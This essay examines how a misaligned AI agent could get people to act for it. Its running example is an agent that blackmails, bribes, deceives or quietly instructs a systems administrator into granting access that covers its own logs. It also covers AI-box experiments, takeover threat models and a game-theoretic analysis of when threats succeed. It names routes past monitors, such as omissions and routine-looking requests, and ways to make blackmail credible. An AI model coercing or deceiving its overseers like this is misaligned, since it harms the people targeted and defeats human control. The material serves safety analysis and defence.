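# How an AI could coerce or manipulate people into carrying out its plans

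## What does it mean for an AI to coerce a person, rather than persuade, pay or deceive them?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that cannot do something itself may get a person to do it. The system might threaten the person, pay them, lie to them, persuade them or simply tell them what to do. Coercion is therefore one form of a wider risk. Researchers in AI safety, who study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, worry about this risk because people can lift so many of the barriers around computer systems. A person whose action carries out a step of an AI's plan is a *human intermediary*, whether or not they know about the plan.

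The systems that matter most here are *AI agents*. A chatbot produces text for someone to read, while an agent, usually built on the same kind of language model, takes actions through tools, such as sending email, operating a browser, or editing and running code. Someone gives the agent a task, and it picks its own steps and adjusts them to the results.

Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, define a *misaligned AI* as a system that acts autonomously in pursuit of a goal contrary to that of its developers or users. Such a system can arise by accident, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and the goal a system learns may match the intended one only in the situations that came up in training. An *instrumental goal* is one that a system pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. Staying in operation is the usual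 example, since a system that is switched off achieves nothing. Freedom from restrictions is another, which is why Dassanayake and colleagues expect misaligned systems with quite different final goals to resist the same guardrails.

The subject here is AI coercion in which no human being wants the threat made. This includes cases where a company gives its agent an ordinary task and the agent uses threats to carry it out, although nobody chose that method. A criminal who has a chatbot write extortion letters presents a different problem, because the criminal makes the demand and collects the money, and an arrest ends the scheme.

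Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain one of its databases. The agent can read staff email, because maintenance requests arrive that way, but it can't change anything outside the database. It could work faster with administrator rights over the whole network, but those rights would also give it control over the logs of its own actions. Only the company's systems administrator can grant them. She is a *gatekeeper*, a person who must approve an action before it can take effect. The agent writes to her, and whether it is coercing her or doing something else depends on what the message contains.

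### Threats, offers and baselines

Most philosophical work on coercion goes back to an essay, "Coercion", that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Even Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, where he defends a rival account, grants that the vast majority of later theories follow Nozick in treating coercion as pressure that one agent puts on another's will by means of threats. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry, P coerces Q if and only if:

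1. P aims to keep Q from choosing some action A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason for not doing A is to make that consequence less likely.

Suppose A is leaving the agent's rights unchanged. The agent writes to the administrator that her manager will receive some of her emails unless she changes those rights by evening, and she changes them to prevent this. All six conditions hold if software can have aims. The emails are the agent's *leverage*, which is whatever makes a threat effective. Control of an account or power over someone's job can also be leverage.

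The fourth condition is only that she believes the threat. An agent that can't send the emails could still coerce her by bluffing, as long as the threat is *credible*, meaning that she expects the agent to carry it out if she refuses and drop it if she complies. The fifth condition is more contentious. If she forwards the message to the security team, then on Nozick's account the agent has only attempted coercion. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that most theorists agree, while a minority count the threat as coercion whether or not the target gives in. Anyone assessing AI systems needs to know both how often a system makes threats and how often people yield to them, because it is easy to present a count of threats as a count of people who yielded.

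Nozick's conditions do not yet separate a threat from an offer, because both have the form "P will bring about C if and only if Q does A". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or a pharmaceutical company. We can tell threats from offers by comparing the half of the proposal the recipient likes less with a *baseline*, the situation the recipient would otherwise be in. If that half is worse than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. The robber's less welcome half is "keep your money and I hurt you". People who keep their money do not normally get hurt, so he is making a threat. A travel agent's is "don't pay and you get no holiday". Nobody normally gets a free holiday, so the agent is making an offer. By the same test, "change my access or your manager sees these" is a threat and "change my access and I will send you money"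 is an offer.

Threats are harder to tell from offers when people disagree about what is normal. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, regardless of how the slave behaves. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if and only if the slave does A. This is an offer when compared with what usually happens (the predictive baseline), since the slave stands to gain, but a threat when compared with what ought to happen (the moral baseline). Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave surely prefers a world without beatings, so the proposal counts as a threat.

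That gives the right answer in the slave's case, but preference is an unreliable standard. The philosopher Michael Gorr proposed letting the recipient's preferences decide every case. This seems absurd, because most people would prefer free electricity, so a utility that cuts off customers for not paying would be coercing them. Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) replaces preferences with a two-part test. The proposer must intend to leave the target worse off than the target *ought* to be, often by violating a right, and the target must have no reasonable choice except to give in. Critics reply that a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" is plainly coercing the gunman and is right to do so, which is hard to explain if coercion is wrongful by definition.

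The dispute matters in practice for AI because blackmail can count as a threat by one standard and not by the other. If the emails show that the administrator has been claiming overtime she never worked, her manager has every right to know. Exposure would therefore leave her far worse off than she expected to be, but no worse off than she is entitled to be. Kiener describes a solution that some of Wertheimer's allies favour, in which an act that is legitimate by itself becomes illegitimate when someone ties it to an unrelated demand. This seems right, since an agent that reports the false claims is doing an auditor's job, while one that keeps quiet in exchange for access is blackmailing her.

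An offer can also involve coercion. David Zimmerman imagined a destitute person on an island who is offered work for very low pay. If the employer has been preventing anyone from building boats, Zimmerman held, the offer is coercive, because it should be compared with the situation the worker would be in without the employer's interference. Some philosophers reply that blocking the boats is coercive but the offer is not. Either way, Zimmerman's baseline is the most useful one for AI agents. If an agent has been quietly delaying the administrator's other jobs for a week and now offers to speed them up in return for wider access, the offer improves on what she has come to expect but still leaves her worse off than if the agent had left her work alone.

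Outright force plays little part in how an AI would coerce people into carrying out its plans. Anderson and others object that Nozick's theory of coercion leaves force out, and an AI agent that locks someone's account does constrain them. But force works better for stopping people than for getting them to perform a particular act, such as getting an administrator to change a setting the AI needs changed.

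### Where manipulation differs

A coerced person may be reasoning well. The administrator reads the threat, weighs her job against a change of settings, and gives in because her reasoning is sound. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) likewise reports that writers typically distinguish manipulation from coercion on one side and from rational persuasion on the other.

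The definition of manipulation is much less settled. One group of theories holds that manipulation bypasses reason, most plausibly because the target does not notice the influence and so never thinks about it. This fits subliminal cues and misdirection, but people also call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, and those are obvious to the target. A second group treats manipulation as trickery that induces a false belief or an unwarranted emotion, such as the jealousy Iago provokes in Othello. These theories have trouble explaining peer pressure, which need not involve a trick. A third group treats manipulation as a form of pressure. The stock example is a doctor who lets a patient see that refusing a drug will upset the doctor, so the patient takes it to keep the peace. On this view, manipulation gradually becomes coercion as the pressure rises, and the line falls roughly where a rational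 person could no longer be expected to resist.

Some philosophers have concluded that no definition of manipulation will cover every case. Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that instances of manipulation only resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees. An older proposal by Joel Rudinow defines manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness, but leaves it unclear what the two have in common. This is a real defect in a theory, but it matters less in practice, because someone trying to protect an administrator can guard against lies and guilt trips without knowing why one word covers both. For that purpose, manipulation means steering someone by deception or by exploiting emotion or bias, and does not include threats.

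### A taxonomy from AI safety

AI safety researchers often use the word "manipulation" more broadly. Dassanayake and colleagues divide it into incentivisation, persuasion and deception, each with two forms. They are writing about misaligned systems that AI companies use internally, where staff give the systems instructions and act on their advice.

| Type | Form | How it works | A technique they list |
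|---|---|---|---|
| Incentivisation | Inducement | Adds a reward for complying | Bribery |
| Incentivisation | Coercion | Adds a penalty for refusing | Blackmail with compromising information |
| Persuasion | Rational | Gives reasons that are valid, at least on the surface | Logical argument for a request |
| Persuasion | Non-rational | Exploits social, emotional or cognitive biases | Small agreements that lead to larger ones |
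| Deception | Explicit | Makes false claims | Impersonation |
| Deception | Implicit | Leaves out contrary evidence | Withholding key details |

A philosopher would strike at least coercion and rational persuasion from this table, since philosophers treat the latter as the opposite of manipulation. The mismatch arises because Dassanayake and colleagues define a manipulation attack by its purpose, which is to sway employees towards outcomes that benefit the system and harm the employees or the company. Any method of swaying them counts. A security team has some reason to define it this way, since a bribe, a lie and a good argument can all lead to the same change of settings. But the broad usage makes numbers hard to interpret, because "the model manipulated the user" could mean that it flattered someone or that it blackmailed them.

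Real attempts also mix the types. Dassanayake and colleagues list "deceptive coercion", in which a system forges compromising material and then threatens to release it. Their table doesn't include simply asking the person, which is the simplest method.

### One request, several routes

In the blackmail case, the administrator knows nearly everything that matters: where the demand comes from, what it is and what will happen if she refuses. She can refuse, but how free she is to do so depends on whether the consequence is an awkward conversation or the loss of her career. The threat usually has to be put into words, so Dassanayake and colleagues expect a monitor, a second AI system that reads the conversation, to catch explicit threats and promises more easily than anything else, though they had not tested this prediction. They add that a system could drop hints and leave the employee to work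 out the rest. The victim is the best witness to blackmail, but she cannot report it without drawing attention to her secret.

If the agent instead offers the employee money, she again knows what she is doing and that it is wrong, but declining leaves her no worse off than before. Dassanayake and colleagues think that a small fraction of ambitious staff might compromise security for an extreme personal gain. The offer and the payment both leave a record. Once she accepts, though, she has something to hide, and the agent can later threaten to expose the bribe.

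Deception takes away the knowledge she had in both of those cases. The agent writes that her manager approved the change on Tuesday, which is false. Or it truthfully writes that the nightly job keeps failing for lack of access, but omits that the new rights cover the logs. She knows she is changing a setting but is mistaken about what the change amounts to. She can still refuse, but she sees no reason to. A call to the manager would expose the false approval. The omission is much harder to find because a monitor reading the conversation would have to notice what is missing, and Dassanayake and colleagues rank this among the most difficult cases.

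Persuasion can look entirely honest. Suppose wider access really would end the failures, and the agent argues for it well. The administrator understands the argument and is free to reject it. A good assistant ought to do the same, which is why Dassanayake and colleagues consider rational persuasion so hard to flag. They suggest looking for one-sidedness and more confidence than the evidence warrants. Any fault lies in the agent's undisclosed purpose, and a philosopher who ties manipulation to hidden intentions would call this manipulation. Non-rational persuasion is easier to recognise. The agent praises the administrator's judgement, or reminds her how reliable the agent has been and asks whether it has earned some trust. She can still say no, though less comfortably, and someone who knows the common biases has a fair chance of spotting the technique in the messages.

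Finally, the agent may just instruct an administrator to extend certain rights by three o'clock. It makes no threat, offers no reward, gives no argument and says nothing false. The administrator knows what she is doing but not why, and she could refuse without penalty if it occurred to her. The company's records contain the whole attempt, but it looks like the day's other requests, so someone would have to compare it with what the agent's task requires to see anything wrong.

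### Does the AI need to feel anything?

An agent could send any of these messages without being angry, greedy or afraid of being switched off. A chess program pursues checkmate without, as far as anyone knows, wanting it. Saying that an agent aims for wider access likewise means that it sends messages that make wider access more likely, and tries another when one fails. Dassanayake and colleagues use a definition of misalignment based on the goal a system acts on, not on what it experiences. To threaten someone, though, an agent needs some grasp of what that person fears. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe and want *theory of mind*, and researchers test AI systems for it by their answers, without assuming anything about whether the systems have experiences.

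According to Kiener, almost all theorists assume that only a person or a group of people can coerce, and that mere circumstances cannot. A storm that makes a captain throw cargo overboard has not coerced him, and if an AI agent is like the storm, it cannot coerce anyone either. But the agent states terms in its message, and what happens next depends on the administrator's answer, whereas a storm does not respond to what the captain throws overboard. A philosopher could still reserve the word "coercion" for persons and use another word for what the agent does, but the administrator would have the same emails to worry about and would still have to decide that evening.

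## Why would an AI act through people, and how does that risk differ from machines acting directly?

The database agent wrote to the systems administrator because she could extend its access rights and it could not. The general argument that AI systems would act through people runs like this:

1. Many goals require, at some point, a physical act, a legal act such as signing a lease, a credential such as a password, or somebody's approval.
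2. Software on a server usually has none of these.
3. People have them.
4. So a system that pursues such a goal has an instrumental reason to get people to help.

An AI doesn't have to be misaligned to act through people. An agent organising a conference needs a caterer, so it emails one. The risk arises when the people whose help it needs would refuse if they knew what the help was for. An honest request would then probably fail, while lies, bribes or threats might succeed. This argument doesn't establish which of these the system would choose. Someone who is threatened knows that something is wrong, so an agent that could get the same change with a routine-looking request would have little reason to blackmail anyone.

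The second premise is becoming less true. Companies give agents passwords, payment cards and control of machinery to make them more useful, and each of these removes a reason to involve a person. The first premise doesn't hold for every goal either, since a system asked to make a program run faster may need nothing outside the program's files. But it could still need people for its instrumental goals. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that a sufficiently intelligent system would try to stay in operation, keep its goals unchanged and acquire more resources, including human ones. People own the servers such a system would run on and can switch it off.

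### How the argument developed

An early version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on AI risk. In a chapter for an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI that starts with an internet connection and ends with its own advanced manufacturing technology. The AI does the science itself and orders materials by email, but someone has to receive the parcels and combine their contents. The plan therefore needs one person who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled", in the wording quoted in MIRI's *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* (2014). It is much easier to believe that the AI could find this helper than that it could complete the scientific steps.

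Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats influence over people as a distinct capability, listing "social manipulation" among six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world. The others are strategy, hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a reading group's summary of the chapter, an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it favours. It would do much of this while preparing covertly and pretending to be friendly. A reconstruction of the book's argument, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, includes humans among the resources that such an AI could bring under its control.

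But Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A system that could outmanoeuvre all the world's diplomats, lobbyists and con artists put together would get whatever help it needed, more or less by definition. It is unclear whether any system will come close to that.

Ord argues that an AI would not need robots to take over if it could "entice or coerce people to do its physical bidding." He blames Hollywood for the belief that robots are necessary. He points out that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan were not unusually strong, and that each gained power by using words to convince millions of others to fight. In his illustrative pathway, the AI copies itself across insecure computers, steals money through them, and then gains human helpers by blackmail, propaganda or payment. By that point it would be as powerful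 as a well-resourced criminal underworld and much harder to eliminate. Ord notes that human criminals have already done each of these things over the internet. He calls the later steps, such as manipulating the leaders of major powers, more speculative, and he considers the case for existential risk from AI more speculative than the case for any other major risk in his book.

His historical examples show that words can be enough, but they only partly apply to an AI. All three men led openly for many years and offered followers something they wanted. They also succeeded where many more people tried and failed. An AI that had to hide what it was would lack some of their advantages but have others, such as the ability to run many conversations at once.

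*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, does not assume that the AI must be cleverer than people. Karnofsky supposes that developers build a system that can do anything a remote worker can. Using a colleague's estimates of what training and running it would require, he calculates that the computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equivalent to between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He compares the copies to a vast number of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. The AIs would still need human allies, for example to rent property and servers, and Karnofsky expects them to recruit these allies through deception, threats, or sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge.

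Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* compares an AI on its owner's servers to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The AI could get people to help by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or simply by asking. The comparison shows that a person who can only send messages can direct violence and collect money. But a crime boss usually enters prison with an organisation outside and a reputation that makes his threats credible. An AI would have to build both from nothing or use somebody else's.

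Yudkowsky and Soares also cite real events. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, many of them demanded it back. In another case, text from a language model led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. These events suggest that getting people to act can be quite easy when the act requires little of them. They are not evidence that an AI can carry out a plan through people because, as Yudkowsky and Soares stress, neither system was trying to gather a crowd. The GPT-4o case is more interesting because those users were campaigning to keep a system running, which is what a system would need from people according to the instrumental argument.

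### The AI-box experiments

In the early 2000s, people who worried about dangerous AI often suggested keeping it on a computer whose only outside connection was a text channel to its programmers. Yudkowsky answered that a sufficiently intelligent AI would persuade someone to let it out. When people told him that nothing could persuade them, he offered to play the AI himself.

Yudkowsky played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, who alone could release it. They talked over a private chat channel. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and he would receive a small sum if it stayed in the box. Nathan Russell played for 10 dollars in March 2002 and David McFadzean for 20 dollars in July. Both let the AI out. Yudkowsky later wrote in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he then played three more games against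 people who offered stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won one and lost two, so he won three of the five games overall.

The rules exclude most of the ways a real AI might get help. The person playing the AI may not offer or threaten anything outside the game, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper makes it knowingly, so tricking him into typing the words doesn't count. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, an account of a later game between other players, explains that the AI can still make threats within the story. But the gatekeeper knows that nobody will carry them out. The games therefore test persuasion, and provide very little evidence about what people would do if the AI really had their emails.

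Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. The players agreed to reveal only the outcome, so nobody else can judge whether the gatekeepers were responding to the AI's arguments or to something about the game, such as the chance to make a point about AI risk. Gatekeepers who lose may also be more likely to write about their games. The last three games, one of which Yudkowsky won, are too few to establish that people hold out better when more money is at stake. If the reports are honest, though, the games undermine the confident claim that no combination of words could get a forewarned person to open the box.

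They also used a single gatekeeper with nobody to consult. Yudkowsky suggested harder versions, including one in which several gatekeepers must agree and any of them can tell the others if approached privately. That is closer to how a careful organisation protects something important.

### Hacking the system or asking the administrator

Suppose the database agent can either exploit a flaw in the access-control software to grant itself administrator rights or get the administrator to grant them.

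If the agent attacks the software, it meets technical safeguards. Engineers can fix the flaw, restrict what the agent's account can reach and set alarms for unusual activity. Most of these safeguards do nothing if the agent goes through the administrator, because she is allowed to make the change. The remaining obstacles are her judgement, her fear of losing her job and any rule that a second person must sign. She might normally refuse an odd request because granting it could get her fired, but if she is being blackmailed, refusing could get her fired too.

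Direct action is usually much faster. An agent that has found a flaw can use it in seconds, while the administrator may not read her email until the next morning and may then want time to think. Yudkowsky's rules for the box game let the AI player skip such delays, so if the gatekeeper asks for a week, the week passes at once. A real agent would have to wait, and during that week the administrator might talk to a friend or someone else might spot the message. But waiting matters less to a system with no deadline, and a system that can write to a thousand people at once doesn't need any particular one of them to answer quickly.

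It is harder to say which route is easier to detect. An attack on the software may set off an alarm, or it may leave only a log entry that no one reads. Going through the administrator creates a witness, but a blackmailed administrator may keep quiet to protect a secret, and a deceived one has seen only what looked like an ordinary request. In either case, the record shows an authorised employee making an authorised change. Karnofsky describes the same problem on a larger scale. If human allies buy the land and rent the servers, a base of operations for AIs is officially human property, and the authorities would struggle to detect it.

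Acting through a person also changes who appears responsible. Investigators of an attack on the software would look at the agent's account and then at the company that made the agent, but if the administrator changes the setting, they would start with her because her name is on the record. She may not be able to explain why she did it, or, if the agent blackmailed her, she may prefer to take the blame for carelessness. Her employer may then respond by retraining its staff while the agent keeps running.

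The two routes differ most in how they fail. A failed attack on the software gains the agent nothing and may set off an alarm. People can fail in many more ways. The administrator might refuse, stall, or grant the wrong rights by mistake. She might agree and then lose her nerve, or pretend to cooperate while the security team watches. Machines under an AI's control can break down or meet a situation their software can't handle, but they don't have second thoughts or tell anyone what they were asked to do. An agent with the right access can delete a log after the job is done, but the administrator will remember the message for years, and may describe it once she has left the company and has less to lose.

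Acting through people is therefore most attractive to an AI when it needs one person to do a single task, preferably one that looks ordinary. It becomes less attractive as the plan involves more people or takes longer.

### Objections to the argument

A takeover, unlike a change of settings, would seem to need many people, and secrets shared by many people tend to come out. If each participant independently has a 1 per cent chance of telling someone, the chance that nobody tells is about 90 per cent with ten participants, 37 per cent with a hundred, and under 1 per cent with five hundred. Real participants are not independent, since one arrest can frighten the rest into silence or start a rush to confess, but a leak still becomes more likely as more people take part.

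An AI might keep its helpers from exposing a plan by dividing it into jobs that each seem innocent, since people who don't know there is a secret can't reveal it. It might also need very few people. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI could perhaps manage with a couple of human assistants in the right place. Or it could mostly avoid the need for secrecy. A commenter on MIRI's request suggested that an AI could gain its resources legally, by running a very successful business. Finally, a leak would only stop the plan if people acted on it. Karnofsky expects some warning signs before an AI takeover but doubts they would be enough, because AIs might start fighting quite suddenly once they saw a chance of winning, as people do in civil wars and revolutions.

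The replies work best for an AI that can do nearly everything itself. An AI that needs human engineers, accountants and guards can't hide the purpose of their work from all of them for long, because skilled people ask about it and need to know it to do the work well. Karnofsky's scenario partly avoids this problem. His AIs are no cleverer than people, but there are so many copies that they can do the skilled work themselves and need humans mainly as owners, tenants and signatories.

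Another contributor to the same discussion doubted that an AI would gain much by controlling a person or company with authority. A chief executive can negotiate a merger, but staff would not obey an order to start producing weapons. Authority comes with a role, and people stop obeying orders that fall too far outside it. A different contributor replied that a large technology company could buy up robot manufacturers without explaining why, and that the press would invent plausible reasons for it. Both points seem correct, so an AI that works through an institution can probably get a great deal done as long as each step resembles the institution's normal business.

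The *robotic infrastructure* objection concerns the more extreme scenarios, in which an AI kills or disables most of humanity. Data centres need electricity, repairs and replacement chips, and making chips requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains. An AI that destroyed the workforce would soon lose the power it runs on. To keep running, it would first need robots that could operate power stations and factories and also build more robots. Building enough of them would take time and be hard to hide, and people could attack the factories while they still had the means.

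The lack of capable robots is a good reason to doubt that an AI would wipe people out early on, but not to doubt that it would use them. If the AI still needs power-station workers to keep turning up, it has a reason not to harm them, but also a reason to deceive, pay or threaten them. It might not have to build robots secretly, because companies already want them and would buy them openly. Yudkowsky and Soares add that software limits today's robots more than hardware does, so a capable AI might close much of the gap by writing better control programs. They also expect companies to put AIs in charge of robot fleets without any prompting.

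Perhaps the deepest objection is that intelligence does not guarantee influence. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans their dominant position, but Davis pointed out that a much larger increase earlier in our evolution had no such effect. Davis also asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison for a superintelligence and a human than Bostrom's human and mouse.

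A member of the reading group offered a partial answer. Human power has grown enormously over the last 20,000 years without a matching change in the brain, because people accumulated tools and knowledge. Intelligence alone may therefore not bring extreme power, but an AI that has absorbed much of what people have written down would have accumulated knowledge as well. Karnofsky's argument avoids this dispute because it depends on the number of AIs. Davis's point is still a reason not to assume that a more capable model must be better at getting people to do things, since a person who has decided not to read a message is hard to influence however intelligent the sender is. Someone has to measure that ability directly, in the situations where it would matter.

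### Human cooperation as a check on power

People's ability to refuse has protected societies from human tyrants too. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, notes that even dictators depend on soldiers, on civil servants to carry out their decisions, and on a workforce to run the economy. Anyone who wants to seize power has to win over enough of these people, and some of them will refuse orders they consider illegal or wrong. Forethought argues that mature democracies rarely experience military coups partly because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. This protection has never been perfect, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when they could stop other forces from intervening.

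Automation would weaken the check on power that comes from needing people's cooperation. If robots replaced soldiers and AI systems replaced officials, a leader could give an illegal order without having to persuade anyone to follow it. A general strike would lose much of its force if machines could do the strikers' jobs. A secret weapons programme with no human staff would have no one who might tell the press. Forethought is describing AI systems much more advanced than those that existed when it wrote, and expects competition between armies and between companies to push automation forward.

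Forethought focuses mainly on a person who uses AI to seize power. But a misaligned AI that sought power for itself would face the same check, since it too would need soldiers and officials for as long as humans do those jobs. Forethought also considers a mixed case in which someone stages a coup with AI systems that only seem loyal, and the systems later take power from that person.

The risk of an AI acting through people would partly fade as machines came to depend on people less. An AI that could run its own power stations would have no reason to threaten the people who used to run them. But this lower risk of coercion would hardly be reassuring, because those people could no longer stop the AI by refusing to cooperate.

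An AI's dependence on people is also unlikely to end everywhere at once. Some tasks stay with people because machines can't do them, and others because the law requires a person, as with voting, judging a case or signing for a company. An AI that could do all of a country's physical work might still need a minister's signature. As the AI needs fewer people, each one who remains becomes a more valuable target and has fewer colleagues who might notice that something is wrong.

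People also decide how quickly to automate, since someone has to approve the contract that puts AI systems in charge of a factory or a military unit. Forethought worries that officials will approve such contracts too hastily in a crisis, and a misaligned AI that advised them or had leverage over them would have a strong reason to encourage this. Forethought's recommended protections include training AI systems to follow the law and buying military systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single person commands enough of them to stage a coup. AI systems that refuse illegal orders could partly replace the check that reluctant soldiers now place on a human plotter. They would help against a misaligned AI only if they weren't misaligned in the same way, which is a reason to make sure the suppliers are independent in practice.

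## When does a threat work, and could an AI make one that does?

Yudkowsky, Ord and Karnofsky all include threats among the ways an AI might get people to help it. But a threat works only if the target gives in. In the late 1950s, economists studying nuclear deterrence worked out much of the theory of when a target should give in. The theory doesn't depend on who or what makes the threat, so it applies to the database agent as well as to a kidnapper.

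### Why threats are hard to believe

Daniel Ellsberg, in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the text of his 1959 lecture, treats blackmail and deterrence as the same activity, influencing someone's choice by threats. He describes it as a game in which the victim complies or resists, and the threatener accepts the result or punishes the victim.

| | Threatener accepts | Threatener punishes |
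|---|---|---|
| **Victim complies** | The threatener gets what it demanded | The victim pays twice |
| **Victim resists** | The threat was empty | Both lose |

Ellsberg observes that punishing the victim usually hurts the threatener too. A threatener who thinks only about what happens next will therefore back down once the victim has resisted, and a victim who realises this will resist.

Some threats avoid this problem. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), points out that someone who threatens to fight if attacked is only describing what he would do anyway. The difficult case is a threat to do something the threatener would have no reason to do, such as ramming a car that doesn't give way. Such a threat can still be sensible, because if it works, it never has to be carried out. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, includes this difficulty in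 its account of extortion, in which carrying out the threat must leave the extorter worse off than either dropping it or never having made it.

The database agent is in this position. If the administrator refuses and the agent forwards her emails to her manager, it still doesn't have its access rights, and she no longer has a reason to hide its message.

Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat believable. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it would lose by backing down, make the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or appear irrational (or, like Hitler, be irrational). Schelling illustrates the first with a driver who speeds up until he can't stop. If the other driver sees this, she has to yield, because only she can still prevent the crash. People can also stake their reputations, as a union does when it can't let the other employers it deals with see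 it back down.

Anger can also make a threat credible. In a game from *Credible Threats* (2025), the first player can share a sum, keeping 7 and leaving 13, or grab 17 and leave 3. After a grab, the second player can accept the 3 or punish, which leaves both with nothing. A second player who cares only about money would accept the 3, so their threat to punish wouldn't be credible. But people whose threats are ignored become more frustrated than if they had made no threat, and may then prefer to punish. If the first player expects this, the threat is credible. It is unclear how this carries over to an AI. The administrator might expect software to drop the matter because it has no temper, or to do exactly what it says it will.

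Contrary to a common argument, a threat can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. Slantchev (2014) makes this point in *Credible Commitments in Deterrence & Compellence*. Schelling had made the same point with cars. A threat to smash an old car with a new one may succeed if the other driver believes it. An AI agent's threat to expose an employee could therefore be credible even if the agent might be shut down for it while she might suffer only an awkward month.

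### What the target compares

Let *h* be the harm the administrator would suffer if her manager saw the emails, and *c* the cost to her of complying, including the risk that someone catches her. She thinks the emails will get out with probability *q* if she refuses and *r* if she complies. Refusing costs her *qh* on average. Complying costs her *c* + *rh*, because she pays the cost of complying and may suffer the harm anyway. She does better by complying only if

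*c* + *rh* < *qh*, which is the same as *c* < (*q* − *r*)*h*.

Suppose *h* = 100, *q* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.4. Her expected loss is 60 if she refuses and *c* + 40 if she complies, so she should comply only if *c* is below 20. That limit is much lower than the size of the threatened harm would suggest. If we allowed for a bluff but ignored the chance that the agent would expose her after she complied, we would put the limit at 60.

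A credible threat, as defined earlier, has a high *q* and a low *r*, and the inequality shows why it needs both. If the administrator thinks the emails will get out whatever she does, *q* equals *r*, so she gains nothing by complying, however great the harm. A threatener who seems to punish people at random has the same problem. Threatening a greater harm doesn't always help either, because raising *h* can lower *q* if the threat becomes too extreme for the target to believe.

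Real people don't follow this inequality exactly. Someone facing ruin may give up a lot to avoid even a small chance of it, and someone else may refuse on principle, whatever the consequences. We can account for these reactions by adjusting *h* and *c*, but then we can't predict what a person will do without knowing them. Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art, since the payoffs are subjective. The inequality still helps us see which changes make compliance more or less likely.

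### Why a blackmailer can't easily promise to stop

Most discussion of threats concerns *q*, whether the threatener would carry out the threat. With blackmail over a secret, the harder problem may be *r*, the chance that complying won't end the matter. The agent can promise to delete the emails once it has access, and it can delete a copy while the administrator watches, but it can't show her that no other copy exists. If *r* were 0, she should accept any demand that harms her by less than 60. At *r* = 0.4 the limit is 20, and at *r* = 0.55 it is 5.

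Schelling treats promises as a separate problem. A kidnapper who has lost his nerve might be glad to release his prisoner if the prisoner could guarantee not to inform on him. The prisoner would gladly give that guarantee, but neither can find a way to make it binding. Companies can make binding promises more easily because they can be sued. The "right" to be sued lets a company borrow money or sign a contract, since the other side knows it can go to court.

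Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report on the risks that arise when many AI systems interact, notes that ransomware works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the files. Victims who pay can check whether their files have been restored, whereas blackmail victims have nothing they can check to confirm that the blackmailer kept the bargain.

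*r* could be fairly low in the administrator's case, because an agent that exposed her after she had helped would lose a useful helper, and she could retaliate by showing people its message. She and the agent each already have information that could harm the other. Schelling suggests that the kidnapper's prisoner could create this kind of bond by confessing to something he would not want known.

But the bond does not stop the agent from making more demands. Suppose the administrator is sure that the agent will keep quiet as long as she obeys, but expects five demands and would lose 15 by meeting each one. She would lose 75 by meeting them all and 60 by refusing at the start, so she should refuse the first demand, even though it would be worth meeting if it were the only one. Someone who has to decide by evening may not think that far ahead.

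So far she can only comply or refuse. If there is a single demand and it costs her 15, complying costs 55 in total and refusing costs 60, so she complies. Now suppose she can also report the threat to a security team. Reporting costs her 10 in embarrassment, and the team acts quickly enough to reduce the chance of exposure to 0.3. The total is then 40, so she reports. But if her employer would punish her for what is in the emails, so that reporting costs her 30 before anything leaks, the total rises to 60 and she complies. Whether a reporting channel helps therefore depends on how the employer treats the person who uses it, and on whether anyone can cut off the agent's access before it reacts, because once the agent knows she has reported it, it has little left to lose by sending the emails.

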